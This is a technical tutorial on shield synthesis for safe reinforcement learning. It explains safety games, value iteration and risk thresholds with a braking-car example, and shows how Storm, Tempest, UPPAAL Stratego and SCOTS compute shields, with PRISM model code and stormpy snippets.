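# Software tools for shield synthesis in reinforcement learning: Tempest, UPPAAL Stratego, Storm and SCOTS

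## What a shield synthesis tool takes in and computes

Shield synthesis is the automatic construction of a safety filter, or shield, for a learning agent. The shield runs alongside the agent and keeps it from taking actions that are unsafe according to a model of the environment. A program computes the shield in advance from this model and a statement of what must never happen. Storm, Tempest, UPPAAL Stratego and SCOTS can do all or much of this work for different kinds of model.

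In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at every step, the environment changes state, and the agent receives an observation of the new state and a number called the reward. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible on average. To find such a policy, the agent has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, and on a real machine a few of these trials can do damage.

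Subtracting reward for every accident makes an agent safer but does not guarantee safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, with a cost of 1 per hit and a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball go dead. The learned strategy was still unsafe. They also varied the penalty from 0 to 1,000 across several test systems. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not rule out violations. The agents with the lowest running costs were unshielded ones with small penalties, and they broke the safety rule.

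### Where the idea came from

Shields began in hardware design. In 2015 Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed attaching a small component to a chip design too complex to verify. Their running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and schedules for the time of day, but a few rules must always hold: the two roads never have green together, both go red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs. It must ensure that the final outputs obey these rules, which Bloem and colleagues called correctness, and overwrite an output only when it would break one, which they called minimum interference.

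In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at the AAAI conference in February 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues replaced the chip design with a learning agent and kept both demands. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point to similar, older ideas in supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it.

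### The model

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions and a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Learning also requires a reward function, but safety does not depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying over a grid in a southwest wind. If it steers north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building in cell 5B with probability 1 − p.

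If nobody has the data to estimate p, or the user wants a guarantee that holds whatever the wind does, one can replace the probabilities with a second player, the environment, that chooses among the outcomes. The result is a safety game, in which the controller tries to stay in safe states forever and the environment may respond to each of the controller's actions with any outcome the model contains. In the drone's game, the environment picks 5B. The drawback is that a safety game doesn't distinguish a likely event from a very unlikely one, so the controller must be ready for both.

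A stochastic game, which lies in between, is an MDP with an added opponent who controls some of the states. Chance still decides the outcomes of actions, but the analysis assumes that the opponent makes the worst choice for the agent. This suits an environment where some events have known frequencies, such as a sensor failing once in a thousand readings, and others do not, such as another driver's actions. Papers often count chance as half a player, so they call an MDP a "1½-player game" and a stochastic game with an opponent a "2½-player game".

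The model given to the tool is almost always an abstraction of the environment, a smaller, finite model that keeps what matters for safety. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues drop the temperature and the delivery address, since neither affects whether it hits a wall. The modeller can also divide the range of a continuous quantity, such as a position in metres, into grid cells and treat each cell as one state. The abstraction may be coarse, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning that everything the real environment can do must also be possible in the model. The shield is unsafe if the model leaves out any of this behaviour, and stricter than it needs to be if the model includes behaviour the environment lacks.

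The tool computes the shield without using the agent's reward or learning algorithm. This is a large part of why the method is feasible, because the tool has to analyse only the part of the environment that is relevant to safety, not the neural network inside the agent.

### The safety requirement

A safety requirement states that something bad never happens. Formally, every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Once a drone has hit a building, for example, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The simplest requirements list forbidden states. Others involve time, so the current state of the environment is not enough to determine whether an action is permitted.

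Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must also stay in its new setting for at least three seconds whenever it opens or closes. The time since the valve last moved can't be determined from the water level alone, so they translate the requirement into a six-state automaton that tracks the valve's recent history. They combine this with an abstraction of the tank that divides the water level into a hundred one-litre bands. The resulting game has 602 states, made up of 600 pairs of automaton state and water band, one state for a broken requirement, and one for tank behaviour that the model excludes. In this game, the requirement is again a plain list of forbidden states.

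The tank's shield forbids opening the valve above level 93 because the valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres a second flow in during that time and nothing flows out, a tank at level 94 gains 6 litres and reaches level 100, which the requirement forbids.

### Solving the game

To find out which actions are safe, a tool first finds the states from which the controller can stay safe for ever. Game theorists call this set the winning region. The method is to start with too many states and strike out those that cannot belong:

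W₀ = all states that do not themselves break the requirement

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose every outcome lies in Wₖ

The computation stops when a round removes nothing. Since every earlier round removes at least one state, a finite model needs only finitely many rounds, and the set that remains is the winning region W. In the notation of Brorholt and colleagues, W is the largest set that satisfies

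W = Safe ∩ { s : some action in s has all its outcomes in W }.

Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point because applying the rule to it again leaves it unchanged. The word "largest" is necessary because the empty set also satisfies the equation, and a shield built on it would be useless. Starting from all the safe states and removing only those that must be removed gives the largest solution.

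Könighofer and colleagues do the same computation starting from the unsafe states. They repeatedly add "dangerous" states, those from which the environment can force a move into the set whatever the agent does. With suitable bookkeeping, this takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, but the graph multiplies in size with each variable in the model.

Once W is known, in each state of W the tool allows every action whose outcomes all lie in W. This is the most permissive strategy because it allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe. A strategy here may offer several actions in a state and leave the choice among them open. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a shield as any strategy that wins the safety game, and the most permissive shield as the one with the largest set of actions in every state. Safety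 games always have a most permissive shield. If two actions each keep the play inside W, a shield can offer both, since either one leaves the agent in W with at least one safe action available.

Permissiveness also separates shield synthesis from ordinary controller synthesis, which needs only one safe action per state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the established solvers PRISM and PRISM-games can find strategies for probabilistic models but have no built-in way to export ones that allow several actions per state. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the original shielding papers already built their shields from the most permissive strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction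 in which taking that action would leave a real chance of a violation, however well the agent behaved afterwards.

### A braking car

In an example small enough to work through on a page, a car drives at speed v (0, 1 or 2) towards an obstacle d squares ahead. At each step the controller brakes (v falls by 1, or stays at 0), keeps its speed, or accelerates (v rises by 1, to at most 2). The car then moves as many squares as its new speed, plus one more if it is moving and slips. It crashes when d is 0 or less. The environment decides when the car slips, and the requirement is that the car never crashes.

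The starting set W₀ contains every state with d at least 1. In round one, all states with speed 0 or 1 survive, because a car at speed 0 can stay where it is and a car at speed 1 can brake to a standstill without moving. A car at speed 2 can at best brake to speed 1, which moves it one square forward, or two if it slips, so it needs d to be at least 3. The round therefore removes the speed-2 states at distance 1, where a braking car crashes even without slipping, and at distance 2, where it crashes only if it slips.

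In the second round, the tool checks whether any remaining state depended on the two that were removed. Only the states at speed 2 could have. From distance 3, braking leads to speed 1 at distance 2 or 1, and both of those states are still in the set. No state is removed, so the computation ends. The winning region is d ≥ 1 for speeds 0 and 1, and d ≥ 3 for speed 2.

The allowed actions depend on the new speed that an action produces. New speed 0 is safe anywhere in the region. With new speed 1 the car may end up at d − 2, and at speed 1 it must still have a distance of at least 1, so the action needs d ≥ 3. With new speed 2 it may end up at d − 3, and at speed 2 it must have a distance of at least 3, so the action needs d ≥ 6. Written out by state, the shield is this table:

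| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | brake, keep | brake | no safe action |
| 3 to 5 | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep | brake |
| 6 or more | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate |

A filter that checked only the next step would allow speed 2 from distance 4, because even a slip leaves the car undamaged at distance 1. But the car is then still at speed 2, and even braking moves it forward over the last square. The fixed-point computation detects this danger, and would detect one twenty steps ahead in the same way.

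The example also shows that assuming the worst can make a shield restrictive. Once the car has stopped at distance 2, the shield never lets it move again. Creeping forward one square would be harmless on a dry road, but a slip would carry the car into the obstacle, and the game cannot represent that slips are rare. Adding a probability of slipping turns the model into an MDP, and Storm can then compute how risky each action is. The shield also does not ensure that the car makes progress. Always braking satisfies the table, so the agent has to use its rewards to learn a better policy from the actions the shield allows.

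Real cases have the same structure as the toy car example but many more states. On a road ten squares long, the toy car has thirty non-crash states. Published examples for UPPAAL, the tool family that includes Stratego, include an adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to keep a safe distance from the car in front by accelerating, braking or holding its speed. To compute a shield for a cruise-control model, Brorholt and colleagues divided its state space into about 190,000 cells in a coarse version and 1.5 million in a finer one.

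### When the model has probabilities

In an MDP or a stochastic game, classifying each action as simply safe or unsafe is often too strict. If a drone's motor has a tiny chance of failing each minute, it will almost surely fail eventually, so no action is absolutely safe. The tool then computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The user sets a threshold, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds it. The user often also limits the horizon, for example to the next 20 steps or the life of the battery.

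Like a safety game, a probabilistic shield examines every action, works out its consequences and keeps the acceptable ones. In a safety game, an agent that takes only safe actions stays safe forever. A probabilistic shield loses this guarantee because it judges each action against a threshold, and a long series of individually acceptable actions can add up to considerable risk. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their shield permits a risky action as long as the agent could still meet the requirement by being careful from then on, even if it is not careful at the next step.

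### Enforcement at run time

Pranger and Könighofer divide the work into an offline phase, when the tool computes the shield once, and an online phase, when a small piece of software applies it at every step of training or deployment. This software translates the agent's current observation into a state of the abstract model, for instance by rounding a measured distance to whole squares, and looks that state up in the shield without solving any games.

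The lookup can happen before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the set of allowed actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose the car is at distance 4 with speed 1. A pre-shield gives the agent the list "brake, keep", commonly as an action mask. With a post-shield, if the agent tries to accelerate, the environment receives one of those two actions instead. Whoever sets up the shield decides how to pick the replacement, which can be a fixed choice such as braking or the action with the lowest risk.

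Papers define "pre-shield" and "post-shield" differently. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield a pre-shield if it is active during training and a post-shield if it is applied only after training. Pranger and Könighofer instead distinguish the two by whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action, and either kind can run during training. Most of the papers from Graz University of Technology, where much of this work began, do the same, and the definitions above follow this usage.

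A shield needs a separate rule for states with no safe action. A car that starts at speed 2 and distance 2 is in such a state, so a pre-shield would return an empty list. The usual solutions are to use a predefined emergency action or to allow only the least risky actions available. If the model is correct, a car that starts inside the winning region never reaches such a state, because every allowed action leads to another state in the region.

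The shield's guarantee holds only as long as the model is right. If the real road sometimes makes the car slip by two squares instead of one, the table above permits a crash, because at distance 3 it allows new speed 1 and the car then moves three squares. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game. The controller wins whenever the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, because a shield has to be correct only in environments that match the model. The guarantee also does not cover perception errors. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

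### The four tools

Of the four tools, only Tempest was built for shields from the start. It extends the code of Storm, a probabilistic model checker built for verification, which takes an MDP and a formula and computes the probability that the formula holds. Tempest adds algorithms for stochastic games and can output shields. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presented it as the first tool available for shield synthesis, and five years later Pranger and Könighofer still knew of no other for probabilistic environments. UPPAAL Stratego, from Aalborg University, came out in 2015 in the same volume of conference proceedings as the first paper on shields. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues) never uses the word "shield", but it describes a form of pre-shielding. The tool computes the most permissive safe strategy for a timed game, which is a safety game whose moves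 depend on clocks, and then learns a low-cost strategy inside it. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) does use the term, and introduces a newer component that makes shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete jumps. SCOTS comes from control engineering. It computes controllers for systems described by differential equations by building a grid of cells and solving a game on it. A user who wants a shield has to take the set of safe actions SCOTS finds and connect it to a learning agent.

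## Storm: computing the risk of each action

Storm is the free, open-source probabilistic model checker on which Tempest is built. It computes its answers from the model's equations, without running simulations. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that Storm's developers released it in 2017 after five years of work, and that in a 2019 comparison of such tools it solved more benchmark problems than its competitors and was generally faster. The developers announced version 1.12.0 on Storm's website in March 2026 and 1.13.0 in May, each with a matching release of stormpy, the library that lets Python programs call Storm.

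Storm can compute the probabilities needed for a shield, but it does not produce shields by itself. It analyses MDPs, Markov chains (MDPs with no choice of actions), continuous-time versions of both, and MDPs whose state the agent can only partly observe. It does not analyse games with an opponent.

### Writing the car as a model

The braking car becomes an MDP once slipping has a probability, here 0.1. Listing every state and transition by hand would be tedious for the car and hopeless for a realistic model, so users describe models in a compact language from which Storm generates the states. The most common choice is the language of PRISM, an older model checker. In it the car looks like this:

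```
mdp
const double slip = 0.1;

module car
  d : [0..10] init 10;   // distance; 0 means crashed
  v : [0..2]  init 0;    // speed

  [brake] d>0 & v<2 -> (v'=0);
  [brake] d>0 & v=2 -> 1-slip : (v'=1) & (d'=d-1)
                     + slip   : (v'=1) & (d'=max(d-2,0));

  [keep]  d>0 & v=0 -> true;
  [keep]  d>0 & v>0 -> 1-slip : (d'=max(d-v,0))
                     + slip   : (d'=max(d-v-1,0));

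  [accelerate] d>0 & v=0 -> 1-slip : (v'=1) & (d'=d-1)
                          + slip   : (v'=1) & (d'=max(d-2,0));
  [accelerate] d>0 & v>0 -> 1-slip : (v'=2) & (d'=max(d-2,0))
                          + slip   : (v'=2) & (d'=max(d-3,0));

  [stay]  d=0 -> true;
endmodule

label "crash" = (d=0);
```

The state consists of the variables d and v. Each line that starts with a square bracket is a guarded command, which has an action label, a guard and a list of updates with their probabilities (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017, *PRISM-games*). The guard is a condition on the current state that must hold for the command to be available. A prime marks the new value of a variable. For example, at distance 5 and speed 1, the second "accelerate" command applies. It takes the car to distance 3 with probability 0.9 and to distance 2 with probability 0.1, in both cases at speed 2.

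If several guards hold in the same state, the agent chooses among their commands. The guards of the two "brake" commands never both hold in the same state, because the agent would then have two different ways to brake. The "stay" command is there because every state, even a crashed one, needs at least one action. A larger model can have several modules, say one for the car and one for a traffic light, and commands in different modules that share a label happen together.

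Storm also reads plain lists of states and transitions, as well as JANI, an exchange format devised jointly by the makers of several model checkers. For reliability engineers, it accepts Petri nets and fault trees, which describe how failures of single parts bring down a whole system. Reinforcement learning practitioners may prefer Stormvogel, a Python library that *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses for its tutorial. The user writes one Python function that lists the available actions and another that returns the possible next states with their probabilities, and the library explores the model from the starting state. The tutorial's example is Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states. The user must ensure that the exploration ends, since a counter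 without an upper limit would produce infinitely many states.

### Asking for a probability

Storm's questions build on probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about what a random system will do. A typical PCTL formula for the car is

P<=0.1 [ F "crash" ]

where F stands for "finally", meaning at some point in the future. The formula states that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.1. In an MDP this probability depends on how the agent acts, and the formula counts as true only if it holds for every policy. To get a number instead of a yes or no, the user replaces the bound with a question mark and has to add "min" or "max". Without one of the two, Storm reports an error, because an MDP has no single probability of crashing.

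Whether "min" is the best or the worst case depends on the event. The Storm user guide has an example in which four computers toss coins to elect a leader. The minimum probability that they succeed within 40 steps is 0.3828125, or 49 in 128, and this is the worst case, since a quick election is desirable. A crash is undesirable, so its minimum probability is the best case:

Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]

Storm computes the minimum probability of a crash, which is the probability if the agent takes the safest available action at every step from now on. This measures the risk that careful driving can no longer remove. The maximum probability would be useless for shielding because the agent can always hit the obstacle if it tries to. The maximum is therefore 1 in every state where the car has not yet crashed, and a shield based on it would block every action.

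A limit on the number of steps is written after the F, so F<=20 means within the next 20 steps. Storm can also limit a resource such as energy. Hensel and colleagues explain that it does this without storing the remaining battery charge in the state, which would multiply the size of the model. They list linear temporal logic, a richer language for requirements about the order of events, among the things Storm could not yet check, but the current version supports it.

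### Value iteration

Let x(s) be the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s, and P(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. An unsafe state has x(s) = 1. Everywhere else

x(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the danger in a state is the average danger of the states that follow, weighted by their probabilities, if the agent takes the best action. The equation refers to x on both sides, so Storm cannot simply evaluate it. Value iteration, the usual method, starts from a guess and applies the equation again and again:

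x₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

xₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′), with unsafe states kept at 1

After k rounds, xₖ(s) is exactly the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. If the user asks about 20 steps, Storm can stop after 20 rounds. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time this takes is proportional to the numbers of states, actions and steps. If the user sets no step limit, the values keep rising towards the true probability but may never reach it.

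For the car, two rounds are enough, because the second changes no values. Apart from the crash itself, only the two states that the safety game removed get a value above 0 in the first round. At speed 2 and distance 1, even a braking car is certain to crash, so x = 1. At speed 2 and distance 2, a braking car crashes only if it slips, so x = 0.1.

These are values of states, and a shield has to judge actions. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

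risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

This is the same sum as before without the minimum over actions. If the question covers h steps, the values x(s′) must cover h − 1 steps, because the action takes one.

Suppose the car is at distance 5 with speed 1 and accelerates. With probability 0.9 it arrives at distance 3, where it can still brake in time. With probability 0.1 it slips to distance 2, where braking fails in one case out of ten. The risk is

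0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

One square closer, at distance 4, the car arrives at distance 2 without a slip and at distance 1 with one. The risk is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Since the car's movement depends only on its new speed, one small table holds the risks of all its actions:

| Distance | New speed 0 | New speed 1 | New speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
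| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actions with risk 0 are exactly those that the worst-case game allowed. The probabilities also distinguish among the actions the game blocked. Reaching speed 2 from distance 3 is certain to end in a crash, while reaching it from distance 5 ends in one only if the car slips twice in a row. The user can now set a risk threshold between the two. Under the game, a car stopped at distance 2 could never move again, but now it can creep forward at a risk of 0.1.

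These risks are accurate only if the slip probability is. If p is the chance of a slip, accelerating at speed 1 has a risk of p² from distance 5 and 2p − p² from distance 4. If p is really 0.2, these are 0.04 and 0.36, four times and almost twice the values in the table. When p is not known exactly, Storm accepts an interval instead of a single probability and can compute the result for the least favourable value in it. Volk and colleagues tried this on Orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When they let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the winning probability fell to 0.4315 in the worst case and rose to 0.7961 in the best. They remark that this shift matters much more than the players' strategy.

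### When the iteration stops too early

For questions about the unlimited future, a program needs a rule for when to stop updating its values. Most tools stop once no value changes by more than a small amount ε, such as one millionth, in a round. Hensel and colleagues point out that this rule does not guarantee an answer within ε of the true one. The values may be rising so slowly that they are still far from the true ones when the program stops.

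Stopping value iteration too early can cause a large error. Suppose that in each second a machine explodes with probability one in ten million, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. Both endings are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually explodes is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to 0.0000001. A solver that stops when the change is less than a millionth would stop there and report a risk of almost zero.

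Value iteration approaches the probability of a safety violation from below, so stopping early makes actions look safer than they are, which is dangerous for a shield. Könighofer and colleagues therefore require an upper bound on this probability wherever a tool cannot compute it exactly.

Interval iteration runs two computations side by side, one starting with 0 for every undecided state and the other with 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so once they are within ε of each other, the solver can stop with an error of at most ε. For the machine above, the first round gives 0.0000001 and 0.9999999. The gap is still almost 1, so the solver continues, for about 70 million rounds in this extreme case.

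Before iterating on the upper value, the solver has to find all states from which the agent can avoid danger with certainty and set their values to 0. Otherwise, the upper value can stay too high. For example, a stopped car can stay where it is, and the equation for this action is x = x, which any number satisfies. An upper value that starts at 1 therefore stays at 1, although the true risk is 0. The solver can find the safe states by checking which transitions exist, without using their probabilities.

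Storm offers interval iteration and two newer methods, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration. Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration for a while, guesses an upper bound slightly above the values it has reached, and applies the equation once more to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound. According to Hensel and colleagues, these methods add little overhead, and the tutorial's timings for Orchard are consistent with this. Ordinary value iteration took 0.015 seconds and the optimistic variant 0.018, and their answers differed only in the seventh decimal place. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the precision from Storm's default of 0.000001 to 0.1, the computed probability of winning dropped from 0.631 to 0.582.

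Rounding is a separate source of error. Computers usually store a number like 0.1 in binary with a tiny inaccuracy, and these inaccuracies can add up over many rounds. The methods with two bounds do not remove this problem, because Storm's versions use the same arithmetic. The option "--exact" removes the rounding error by making Storm calculate with fractions. Value iteration would be slow in this mode because the fractions grow very long, so Storm uses other algorithms.

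### From Storm's output to a shield

Storm returns a value for every state and leaves the rest to the user. The first thing to add is the sum that turns state values into risks. With stormpy it takes a few lines:

```
result = stormpy.model_checking(model, formula)
matrix = model.transition_matrix
risk = {}
for state in range(model.nr_states):
    for row in matrix.get_rows_for_group(state):
        risk[row] = sum(t.value() * result.at(t.column)
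                        for t in matrix.get_row(row))
```

Each row of the matrix belongs to one action in one state and holds the probabilities of the next states. Volk and colleagues use the same kind of loop in their tutorial to build a different solver in Python. The user then compares each risk with a threshold and stores the actions that pass. Storm numbers its states and actions, so the user also needs to know that, say, state 17 means distance 5 and speed 1. stormpy's *Examining Schedulers for MDPs* shows the build options that keep the variable values and action names. Finally, the user must write the software that looks up the current state while the agent is learning.

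Storm can directly export a strategy, which model checkers call a scheduler. With the option "extract_scheduler", it returns a scheduler that achieves the minimum probability, but this scheduler contains only one action for each state. For the car at distance 10 and speed 0, all three actions have risk 0, and the scheduler includes only one of them. If that action is "brake", an agent confined to the scheduler never moves. When Volk and colleagues tried to compress the Orchard scheduler into a readable decision tree, the tree came out 15 layers deep, partly because Storm had picked among equally good actions without any pattern.

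An exported scheduler is more useful for checking. Storm can fix the agent's choices to those of the scheduler, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and then compute other properties of that chain. In Orchard, the strategy that is best for winning has a 0.773 probability of gathering all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.912 for a strategy that aims only at cherries. For trained agents, Pranger and Könighofer mention COOL-MC and MoGym, which verify a finished policy but do not restrict it while it runs.

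Hensel and colleagues also list the synthesis of permissive schedulers for MDPs among Storm's features. Like a shield, a permissive scheduler may allow several actions in a state, but it is stricter because every policy that keeps to the allowed actions must satisfy the requirement from start to finish. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that takes four steps and at each one chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 0.1.

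A shield that evaluates each action separately allows B every time, since the agent could still be careful afterwards. If the agent takes B at all four steps, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. A permissive scheduler prevents this by allowing B only once. Könighofer and colleagues still prefer to evaluate actions separately. They argue that permissive schedulers are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, since they restrict the agent's later actions because of a past risk even when it turned out well.

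There is also no single best permissive scheduler. In the example, a scheduler can allow B at the first step, or at the second, and so on, and none of these choices is more permissive than the others. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same difficulty affects every shield meant to keep a total probability below a limit. In the proof, the agent moves with equal probability to one of two states, each with a safe action and one that leads to disaster. The limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the states stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. If the agent chooses the bad action in the first state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that meets the limit, and allowing it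 may let through a policy that doesn't. So, unlike the most permissive strategy in a safety game, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

### Probabilistic shields in learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen and colleagues combined risk calculations of this kind with reinforcement learning. They used probabilistic model checking to keep the agent within safety limits while it learned, and reported better results than earlier safe reinforcement learning methods. The final version appeared at the CONCUR conference in 2020. Könighofer and colleagues cite the work as evidence that shielding can work in environments with billions of states if the model leaves out whatever does not affect safety.

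Their shield, as Heck and colleagues describe it, blocks an action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen factor. This works well where some danger is unavoidable, because the shield always leaves the safest action open. It would change little in the car example, where braking at distance 5 has risk 0. Any positive risk exceeds every multiple of 0, so the shield would block acceleration there, just as the worst-case game does. Heck and colleagues also show that such a shield does not limit the total probability of disaster, for the same reason as in the four-step example.

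All of these calculations assume that the agent knows which state it is in. If fog hides the exact distance to the obstacle, the car may have to choose one action for several possible states. An agent that sees less can never do better than one that sees everything, so risks computed for full visibility can be too low. Volk and colleagues measured this effect in a version of Orchard in which somebody secretly removes fruit before the game starts. Players win with probability 0.666 if they know what is missing and 0.660 if they do not. Storm took significantly longer to compute the second probability. In general, no algorithm can solve such problems exactly, because the agent's best action may depend on everything it has observed so far, so Storm computes a lower and an upper bound instead.

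*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr et al., 2023) addresses this problem for shields. Könighofer and colleagues cite it for conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions. In the fog, a shield with an absolute guarantee would let the car accelerate only if this were safe at every distance consistent with the sensor readings. According to Könighofer and colleagues, such shields are feasible for non-trivial examples. They keep the agent safe and can also help it learn from fewer attempts, especially when rewards are rare.

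## Tempest: shields for games with chance and an opponent

Tempest extends Storm to solve stochastic games, and it returns a shield instead of a list of state values. Storm's developers mention solvers for stochastic games among its internal components, but the list of models users can give Storm includes no games. Tempest reads games written in the language of PRISM-games, a branch of PRISM for models with several players, and adds keywords for shields to the query language.

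Suppose the obstacle in front of the braking car is a parked truck that may roll back one square, once, at any moment. The user knows that the car slips one time in ten, but not when the truck will roll. In a stochastic game, chance still determines whether the car slips, and the opponent decides when the truck rolls.

### Adding the truck to the model

To turn the car's MDP into a game, the user changes the first line from "mdp" to "smg", for stochastic multi-player game, and adds the players and a module that makes them take turns:

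```
smg

player car   [brake], [keep], [accelerate], [stay] endplayer
player truck [wait], [roll] endplayer

module turns
  t : [1..2] init 1;   // 1: car's turn, 2: truck's turn
  r : [0..1] init 1;   // 1: the truck can still roll

  [brake]      t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [keep]       t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [accelerate] t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [stay]       t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [wait]       t=2       -> (t'=1);
  [roll]       t=2 & r=1 -> (t'=1) & (r'=0);
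endmodule
```

The only change to the car's module is a new line, "[roll] true -> (d'=max(d-1,0));", which shortens the distance when the truck rolls. The "player" lines assign each action label to a player. Commands with the same label happen together, so the car can brake only when t is 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the same method to make three robots on a grid move one after another. They need it because their version of PRISM-games, like Tempest, handles only turn-based games, in which a single player controls each state. Each player's move counts as one step, so a limit of 14 steps covers seven moves of the car.

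The equation for the danger x(s) of a state now has two cases. As before, unsafe states have the value 1. Elsewhere

x(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), if the agent moves in s

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), if the opponent moves in s.

The car's risk table is the one from Storm with every distance shifted by one square, because the car has to drive as if the truck had already rolled. The risk of accelerating from speed 1 at distance 5 rises from 0.01 to 0.19, the old value for distance 4.

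### Who is on whose side

Tempest's queries use rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. It extends PCTL, the language of Storm's queries, with an operator that names a coalition, a group of players who work together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this example for their robots:

```
<<robot1>> P>=0.75 [ !hazard1 U<=10 goal1A ]
```

The exclamation mark means "not" and U means "until". The formula is true if robot 1 has a strategy that, whatever the other robots do, gives it a probability of at least 0.75 of reaching goal A within 10 steps without entering a hazard on the way. Players outside the double angle brackets count as opponents, so a game with many players reduces to one between two coalitions.

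As in PCTL, a question mark in place of the bound asks for a number. The risk of a crash in the truck game is

```
<<car>> Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]
```

The risks Tempest returns depend on which players the user names in the brackets. If the user named both "car" and "truck", the two would cooperate to avoid a crash. The truck would never roll, so the risks would be as low as in the game without a truck.

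The minimum in this query is the probability of reaching an unsafe state when the agent does its best to avoid one. The 2026 paper by Pranger and Könighofer may be confusing on this point. They define the risk of an action as a sum over the next states, each weighted with "the minimal probability of satisfying φ", and call φ a safety property. Taken literally, this would be the lowest probability of staying safe, which is high in the safest states. Their example queries, such as Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ], show that φ has to stand for the bad event.

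### Queries that return a shield

The queries in the 2021 paper by Pranger and colleagues are phrased in terms of safety instead of risk. The safety value of an action is the highest probability of staying safe for the next k steps if the agent takes that action now, so it equals one minus the risk. A query for a pre-shield looks like this:

```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
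```

"PreSafety" sets the type of shield, and "gamma=0.9" is the lowest acceptable safety value. The name in double angle brackets is that of the player the shield controls. G stands for "globally", meaning at every step, so the last part asks for the highest probability of getting through the next 14 steps without a crash. For a post-shield the user writes "PostSafety" instead:

```
<PostSafety, lambda=0.95> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
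```

Here "lambda" is a different kind of threshold, which compares each action with the best one available. Both kinds of shield can use either threshold.

The output is a text table with one line per state. Pranger and colleagues print part of a pre-shield for a robot that shares a warehouse with another robot, computed with gamma = 0.8. Each line begins with the number of the state and the values of its variables, which are whose turn it is and the coordinates of the two robots. In state 1, one robot is at (1, 0) and the other at (3, 4), and the rest of the line is

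```
0.9:(0 {e}); 1:(2 {w})
```

These are the allowed actions, each preceded by its safety value. Going east (action 0) has a value of 0.9 and going west (action 2) has a value of 1. Both exceed 0.8, so the agent may choose either.

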